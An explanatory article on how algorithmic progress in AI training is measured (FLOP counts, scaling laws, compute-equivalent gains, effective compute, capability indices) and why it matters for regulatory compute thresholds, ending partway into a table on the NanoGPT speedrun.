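# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI training, and what it means for compute thresholds

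## Training compute and what counts as an algorithmic gain

Algorithmic progress in AI is any reduction, not due to better hardware, in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers contribute to it by designing new kinds of models, improving the training procedure or cleaning up the training data. It occurs alongside two more visible trends, growth in the number of chips developers buy and in the speed of each chip. Algorithmic progress matters for AI forecasts and for laws that use the computation used to train a model to decide whether it needs oversight.

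Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that the computation needed to get the same result from small language models falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year, with data and model size held fixed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of computation and performance.

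### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model consists of parameters, which are a very long list of numbers, and an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions that uses them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer runs a stretch of text through the model to calculate a probability for every possible next token, a step called the forward pass. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and, in the backward pass, works back through the architecture to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this cycle until it has processed billions or trillions of tokens.

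Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all of this, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a short cut for estimating it. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is therefore

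$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule is approximate. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth less than the 5.76 × 10²³ the paper reports. That error is small because training runs differ by factors of thousands.

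FLOP in this sense measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, training Chinchilla in a week would take about 3,100 A100s. In practice it would take far more, because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips. The share of its top speed that a chip achieves is called its utilisation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, suggests a utilisation of 30% for large language models, based on evidence from around 2021. At that rate, training Chinchilla in a week would take about 10,000 chips. When a developer keeps the size of its model secret, outsiders can instead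 estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the top speed and the utilisation.

### Why dollars and hours mix the sources of progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute, algorithms and data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, because developers use more chips, train for longer and buy better processors. Epoch AI also finds that training costs rise 3.5 times a year and that the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying those two rates gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute, so higher spending accounts for most of that growth and cheaper computation for the rest.

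None of this changes how many operations a model of a given ability needs. Better methods and better data both reduce that number, so most estimates of algorithmic progress include data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress contributed a gain of more than four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) over ten years, while compute itself grew by seven orders of magnitude.

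People often describe progress in dollars or hours instead of compute. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019, illustrates the problem with this. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comparing that training run with his own from January 2026, which scored slightly higher on the same set of 22 tests.

| | OpenAI, 2019 | Karpathy, 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from start to finish | 168 | 3.04 | 55 times |
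| Chips | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | |
| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24 | 221 times |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 | about 600 times |

All three ratios are correct, but none measures algorithmic progress. The hours depend on how many chips ran in parallel. Chip-hours don't account for an H100 doing far more work in an hour than a TPU v3, and the cost depends on cloud prices in each year.

Gundlach breaks down a similar comparison, using an earlier replication of GPT-2 that cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. The original cost $43,000 to $50,000, so the cost fell roughly 70-fold. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation. The replication also used about 3 times fewer FLOP, because it used better data and made a single pass through it, while OpenAI had made many passes. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over 2 to higher utilisation and other improvements that don't change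 the operation count. The 70-fold fall in cost therefore includes perhaps a threefold fall in training compute. Even that threefold figure is uncertain, since OpenAI never reported how many times GPT-2 went through its data. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, other sources give 12, 20 or 100, and he warns that errors of this kind could eliminate the remaining factor or make it considerably larger.

A FLOP count avoids most of these problems, because a multiplication counts once whichever chip performs it and whatever the chip cost. Some hardware effects still complicate comparisons, and the most important involves number formats. A chip can store each number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, and it works faster with the shorter format. Epoch AI estimates that the chips researchers used in 2021 had an average top speed of 65 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format and 366 trillion in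 a 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 32 bits to 16 may therefore train several times faster with the same FLOP count.

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse, meaning it sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the N in the rule has to be the number of parameters active per token. Hoffmann and colleagues mention one with 1.7 trillion parameters in total, and note that such models need relatively few FLOP for their size, though the benefit seems to shrink in very large models. The chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, so the equipment needed falls by less than the FLOP.

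Engineers also design methods around particular chips. Flash attention rearranges one step of the calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory, which saves time but barely changes the number of operations. The line between such engineering and an algorithmic gain is partly subjective. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the changes behind recent records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It classifies flash attention as engineering, but classifies wider use of a 16-bit format as machine learning, alongside changes to the model itself.

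A FLOP count misses very little of the speed-up in that contest. Gundlach estimates that improvements outside the FLOP count made training only about 1.1 times faster between 2024 and 2026, while nearly all the rest of the speed-up came from fewer operations. But the contest began from code that engineers had already tuned heavily, so FLOP counts may well have missed more in earlier years.

### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

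Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute. Post-training's share of compute has since grown. A September 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

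Most of the theory still concerns pretraining, because pretraining has a clean measure of success. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging over many tokens. They also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. The contest above has a target loss of 3.28, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their formulas depend on how the text is split into tokens. The loss does too, so a comparison between two models is only fair if they use the same text and the same tokens.

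A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates this loss to training compute, model size or data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, writes the basic form as

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used, because human text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. On a graph where both axes go up in multiples of ten, the part of the loss above the floor falls along a nearly straight line. On ordinary axes the curve drops steeply and then flattens out, so each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last.

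The exponent α is small. Kaplan and colleagues, who used a version without the floor, found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, and the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Small improvements in method are therefore valuable. If a new method lowers the loss by 5% at the same compute, the old method would need about 2.8 times the compute to match it. This factor is the new method's compute-equivalent gain, and training compute multiplied by it is effective compute. The small exponent also makes the gain hard to measure precisely, because an error of 1% in the loss shifts the estimated gain by more than 20%.

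On the graph an algorithmic gain moves the whole curve to the left: the same loss for fewer FLOP. Chinchilla is about as pure a case as one can find. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times more tokens, and the field built very large models accordingly. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training over 400 models. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, and for every budget they found a clear valley, a size at which the loss was lowest. Their results fitted the formula

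$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for too few parameters and the third the penalty for too little data. The best balance turned out to be growth in equal proportion, roughly 3.2 times more of each for ten times the compute. They trace the disagreement largely to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment to the parameters at each step. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of learning rates for every run, whatever its length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

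Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by over 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gain came from dividing the same number of operations better between model size and data, not from new chips.

The balance they found is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more tokens because it is cheaper to run. They use more training compute than they would need to reach the same loss, so comparing their models by training compute will underrate their methods.

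### Why regulators care

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as practical because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. They also concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly. Algorithmic progress makes the proxy less reliable over time, because the legal threshold stays fixed while the capability achievable with a given amount of compute rises. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 from 2020, although the two took the same training compute. How quickly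 a threshold becomes outdated depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. If algorithms improved 1.6 times a year, the requirement would take nearly five years to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP. At 3 times a year it would take about two years, and at 60 times less than seven months. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that if the trend continued for long enough, models with such abilities could be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

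## The metrics and how each is calculated

Researchers can compare an older training method with a newer one by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same performance, or how well each performs with the same compute. The metrics in use are each based on one of these comparisons, and they can give quite different numbers for the same pair of methods.

### Compute needed for a fixed performance

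The simplest metric is training compute to a fixed target. A researcher picks a target P*, such as a score on a test, finds the least compute with which each method reaches it, and divides:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P^*)}{C_{\text{new}}(P^*)}$$

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute later image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each later classifier, they multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images in an epoch (one full pass through the training data) and by the number of epochs needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The calculation requires working code for every method and a shared test, but no theory of how performance grows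 with compute.

This metric's weakness is the choice of target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the result could depend on the benchmark. A method may save a great deal of compute on one task and none on another.

A compute-equivalent gain has no target chosen in advance. It uses whatever performance the new method reaches. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for improvements that developers add after pretraining, but the same steps work for any change of method:

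1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance, p.
2. Train a model with the same C by the new method and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ with which the old method would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is the hardest because often nobody has trained the old method at the larger scale. The researcher must then extrapolate the old method's scaling law or accept a lower bound. For example, if an improved model outscores an unimproved one that used 20 times the compute, the gain is more than 20-fold. The old model must also divide its compute well between parameters and data, because a poor split inflates the estimated gain. The result applies only to the benchmark used. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the training compute on science and engineering tests,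 and more than 67 times on mathematics tests.

### The gain as a function of compute

A compute-equivalent gain can change with the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines it as a function. If P(C) is the performance a method reaches with compute C, then f(C) is the number that satisfies

$$P_{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = P_{\text{old}}(C)$$

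The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the split between parameters and data. Most studies report a single multiplier, f(C₀), which is the value of f at one scale C₀.

Whether one reading is enough depends on the scaling laws of the two methods. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is A × C⁻ᵃ for the old method and B × C⁻ᵇ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives

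$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents a and b are equal, the gain doesn't depend on C, so a test at any scale gives the gain for every scale. If b is even slightly larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5, so a gain of 2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP becomes a gain of 20 at 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* draws a similar distinction between "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" innovations, and experiments have found both kinds.

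The switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's has a gain function that one can write down without training anything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes the parameters and data that Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended for a budget C, and puts them into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. It then works out how much compute the better balance needs for the same loss. Dividing C by that amount gives

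$$f(C) = 1.85 \times 10^{-20}\; C \left(\frac{28738}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{20.34}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

This comes to 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. A developer using the new balance at 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore have seen no benefit. The figures at the top of this range are less reliable than those at the bottom, because they depend on the fitted constants holding exactly and on developers having followed the old advice exactly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates a gain of only 2 to 4 times from the same switch at the scale of the largest language models of the time.

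For some pairs of methods, f(C) doesn't exist. If the old method stops improving at a level below the new method's performance, no amount of compute will enable it to match the new method.

### One pair of methods, several gains

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a hypothetical example to show how much the choice of scale matters. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new model with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company uses the scaling law for its 2025 methods to estimate that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain from the better methods is therefore 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

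Now suppose the company runs its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting model is weaker, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is 2.5.

Both numbers are correct. They are values of the same function at two scales. The figure of 3.3 is f(10²⁶), the saving on the model the company actually built, so it is the one to use in explaining how that model became so capable. But part of that saving exists only because the company tripled its compute. The figure of 2.5 is f(2.5 × 10²⁵), the saving the new methods would have produced with no extra compute. Davidson needs that figure because he is studying a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving AI methods while the supply of chips stays nearly constant. It is also the better guide for a compute threshold, since a developer who stays under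 a legal limit can't get the benefits that appear only above it.

One could also measure the gain by finding how much compute the 2026 methods need to match the original 2025 model. Davidson gives no figure for this, but a straight line through his two points on logarithmic axes gives a gain of about 2.1.

| Comparison | 2026 methods use | 2025 methods would use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model as built | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 |
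| 2026 methods on the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 |
| 2026 methods matching the 2025 model | about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2.1 |

The 3.3 figure takes the least compute to obtain of these, because the company has already trained the model, while the 2.5 figure requires an extra training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies are based on the calculation behind the 3.3 figure. He thinks the resulting bias is small, since the companies probably measure every few months and compute grows little in between.

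### Effective compute and its reference method

Effective compute turns the gain into a property of a model:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times \text{gain over the reference method}$$

In Davidson's example, the 2026 model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, measured relative to 2025 methods. Hernandez and Brown describe effective compute as the compute needed to scale up the older method to current abilities, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. They estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold growth in actual compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

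This estimate is more speculative than the rest of the paper, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge. They measured the 25-fold gain at AlexNet's level of performance, then applied it to runs up to 300,000 times larger than those of 2012. This is valid only if the gain does not vary with scale.

The reference method matters as much as the scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Their gain over the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, grows by about 63% a year. The paper takes their gain over an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, to be a constant factor of 2, so that gain does not grow. The models and their performance are the same in both comparisons. An old reference can therefore make progress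 look fast long after the methods have stopped changing, and a claim that effective compute grew by some factor means little unless it names the reference method.

### Splitting the gain between data and parameters

A method can save compute by needing less data, fewer parameters or both. Data efficiency is the factor by which it cuts the data needed for a given performance at a fixed number of parameters. Parameter efficiency is the factor by which it cuts the parameters at a fixed amount of data. Ho and colleagues write both as growth over t years since some reference year:

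$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

They put these in place of N and D in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, then choose the rates that best fit the results of past models. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute, and the doubling times combine as

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

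If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for instance, effective compute would double every 8 months. The method needs only published losses, dates, parameter counts and dataset sizes for many models, so no models have to be retrained. But it assumes that progress follows a smooth exponential and is equally fast at every scale.

Hernandez and Brown split their gains differently, into fewer epochs and fewer operations per epoch, and one can improve while the other worsens. GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014, matched AlexNet after 11 times fewer epochs, but each epoch took about 2.6 times as many operations. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 4.3, rather than the factor of 11 that data efficiency alone would suggest.

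### Performance at a fixed amount of compute

The alternative is to give both methods the same compute and subtract:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{new}}(C) - P_{\text{old}}(C)$$

Measuring the performance gain at fixed compute takes one training run per method and no extrapolation, but the units make gains hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown note that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are 5 points. Researchers also often hold something other than compute constant. Ho and colleagues describe how Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits with modern training techniques and cut its error rate by 60%. He kept the model size fixed, which doesn't fix the compute, and converting the 60% into a compute-equivalent gain would require a scaling law for the old network.

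For language models the usual measure of performance is pretraining loss on a fixed dataset. In symbols, with pᵢ for the probability given to the i-th of T correct tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

Ho and colleagues used test sets drawn from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, because researchers had reported results on them for many years. Comparing loss per token also requires the models to split the text into the same tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 3,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 3.0 and 3.75. This makes loss per token a poor way to judge new methods of splitting text, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* relies on other people's estimates for those methods instead of testing them.

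Converting a difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain also requires estimating the floor. Published fits on two collections of web text put it anywhere from 1.68 to 2.01, so a model with a loss of 2.5 could be 0.49 to 0.82 above it. The choice of floor may not matter much in practice, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and found fairly little effect on its results. The more serious limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything developers do in post-training.

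A capability index includes post-training, because it uses the test scores of finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model m has a single capability Q and each benchmark j a difficulty H and a slope s, and that the score is

$$\text{score}_{m,j} = \sigma\big(s_j\,(Q_m - H_j)\big)$$

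where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of Q, H and s that best reproduce the known scores. Since most models have taken only some of the tests, the overlaps between them tie the scale together.

To separate methods from compute, they then assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

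$$Q_m = k \ln C_m + b_m$$

The parameter k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. k is estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models share one training recipe and differ only in size. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can gain Δb in capability with the same compute, or reach the same capability with compute reduced by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so a year of progress adds about 0.3 units of capability at fixed compute, or cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of about 6.

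As a rough check, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods account for 0.3 of that. With this k, the other 0.25 would require compute to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI reports. But k is hard to estimate, and a smaller k makes the same Δb equivalent to far more compute. Across the three Llama families, the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50.

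### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the capability gained from better methods in the largest training runs of the day. In the formula above, both express the same Δb because k is the same at every scale. If gains depend on scale, the two are no longer equivalent. For example, an innovation that helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP advances the frontier but does not help a laboratory limited to 10²³ FLOP.

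The opposite happens with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains abilities with little training compute, so catch-up progress looks fast even though distillation hasn't improved the largest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

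The result depends heavily on which models are compared. The factor of 6 comes from the models that were the most capable at release. When the same researchers instead follow the models with the highest b, meaning the best methods at any size, the factor rises to about 9. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently and estimates 16 to 60 times a year, including post-training.

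Metrics based on a fixed target can measure only catch-up progress, because somebody has to reach the target first. Hernandez and Brown consider this the main reason their factor of 44 may be far too low as a measure of overall progress. They guess that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No one trained such a system, so no measurement includes that gain.

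For policy, frontier progress affects when a dangerous ability first appears, while catch-up progress determines how soon others have enough compute to reproduce it. Epoch AI describes a worrying case in which novices have enough compute to train models that help with bioweapons shortly after frontier models reach that level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, makes a related distinction between AI systems that can do more research tasks and systems that do the same tasks with less compute. It finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, and calls for better data from frontier models.

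### Converting yearly factors to halving times

Some sources give a yearly factor g and others the time in which the required compute halves. The conversion to months is

$$T_{1/2} = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g}$$

Yearly factors of 3, 6, 16 and 60 correspond to halving times of 7.6, 4.6, 3.0 and 2.0 months, respectively. A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor g of 2 raised to the power 12/T, so a halving time of 8 months is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Halving times make fast rates look closer together than they are. Shortening the halving time from 3.0 months to 2.0 nearly quadruples the yearly factor.

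The conversion also makes it easy to extrapolate too far from a short observation. Hernandez and Brown report that OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota with 5 times less compute two months later, a halving time of about 25 days. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 15,000 in a year. They caution that figures from one research group over a few months belong to a different regime from those of a whole field over several years.

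Similar halving times can describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of 8, 6 and 7½ months agree only by coincidence. Two of them concern the cost of training, and the other concerns the cost of running a finished model. A halving time also depends on whether compute was growing during the period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a halving time of about 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, and about 13 months if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Both results use figures that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has since revised.

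### What could make a metric objective

People who want an objective measure of algorithmic progress may mean one that other researchers can reproduce, one that means the same thing for every developer, or one that a developer can't improve without improving its methods. These goals conflict. A company can calculate its own effective compute quite precisely because it has the scaling laws of its old methods, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Outsiders can build a capability index from public scores, but those scores also rise when a developer trains for the tests or lets the model use more compute on each answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in the index, even with no change to the models.

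Any metric that compares a new method with an old one can also overstate the gain, even by accident, if the old method is poorly tuned. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser that researchers long considered much worse for transformers than its successor, Adam. Later work found that the right settings close most of the gap.

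| Metric | Holds fixed | Data needed | Reproducible | Comparable across developers | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute to a fixed target | Performance | Code and training runs for each method | Yes, with public code | Yes, for the same target | Partly; developers can tune for a known target |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Performance, at a stated scale | A new model and the old method's scaling law | Only if the old method is public | Only with the same reference, scale and test | No; a weak reference raises it |
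| Effective compute | The reference method | Training compute and the gain over the reference | Rarely outside the company | Only with a shared reference | No; an older or weaker reference raises it |
| Performance at fixed compute | Training compute | One training run per method | Yes, with public code | Yes, on the same test | Partly; developers can tune for the test |
| Pretraining loss on a fixed dataset | Test text and tokens, plus compute when comparing methods | The model's probability for each token | Yes, with access to the model | Only with the same tokens | Mostly, if the text stays out of the training data |
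| Capability at fixed compute on an index | Training compute, through the fitted slope k | Many test scores and compute estimates | Yes, though k is uncertain | Yes, where compute is known | No; training for the tests raises it |
| Data or parameter efficiency | Performance and the other input | Dataset sizes and parameter counts | Yes, where developers publish both | Only with the same measure of performance | Partly; a developer can trade one for the other |

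## Retraining models to a fixed target

Two long public records measure how much training it takes to reach a fixed target. One covers image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The other, the contest to train a small language model, began in 2024 and measures training in minutes instead of operations.

### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, set their target at AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. They trained AlexNet and 14 later classifiers from open-source code, mostly with its default settings. The designers of a fifteenth later classifier, EfficientNet-b0, supplied its figures.

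AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to process one image, and EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion. Tripling these figures adds the backward pass. With 1.28 million images in an epoch, and 90 epochs for AlexNet against 4 for EfficientNet-b0, the totals are

$$\text{AlexNet: } 3 \times (0.77 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.28 \times 10^{6}) \times 90 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

$$\text{EfficientNet-b0: } 3 \times (0.39 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.28 \times 10^{6}) \times 4 \approx 6.0 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP}$$

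These figures match the totals OpenAI published. Their ratio is the 44-fold gain, which means the compute needed to reach the target halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Newer models didn't always need less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more, although its final accuracy is higher than AlexNet's. The 16-month figure describes only the model that needed the least compute among those available at each date.

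The factor of 44 also depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and gained the last 0.3 points over the other 28. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. The learning rate mattered more. The standard schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs, and many of the newer models crossed the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown gave every model except AlexNet a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

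A harder target gave a similar rate. EfficientNet-b1 matched ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier with 92.9% top-5 accuracy, with a tenth of the compute, which means the compute required halved every 17 months. The factor of 10 is less certain than the factor of 44, because the two models' compute figures in OpenAI's table differ by a factor of about 23.

For translation and games, Hernandez and Brown used published compute totals instead of retraining models, and estimated how far through its training the newer system had matched the older one. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system for translating English into French, took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers, from three years later, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total and passed Seq2Seq's level about a fifth of the way through, so it needed 61 times less compute to reach that level. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from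 a year earlier, with 8 times less compute. The fivefold reduction for the video game Dota is harder to interpret, because the game's rules changed about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, and some of the original compute went into adapting to those changes.

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, applied the fixed-target design to experience instead of compute, using published training curves to find how many steps of experience each algorithm needed to reach a given score. Experience matters because each trial on a real robot is slow and expensive. The number of steps needed halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games, and every 4 to 9 months on simulated control tasks in which the system sees only images. These are gains in data efficiency, and the compute needed may not have fallen as fast.

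### The NanoGPT speedrun

The main public record today is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan, who sets out the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Entrants get one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They may change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training tokens. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target.

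The starting point was Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, counts 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026, which together made training 33 times faster and cut the time to under two minutes. The time has since fallen slightly further. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a submission of 81.2 seconds from May. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a second-hand account, gives the best human time as 79.7 seconds and reports a claimed time of 77.5 seconds by an automated system from the company Recursive.

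An entrant can save time by training on fewer tokens, by doing fewer operations per token, or by running the same operations faster. Only the first two reduce training compute. Jordan's list of records contains examples of each:

| Record | Change | Minutes | Speed-up | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
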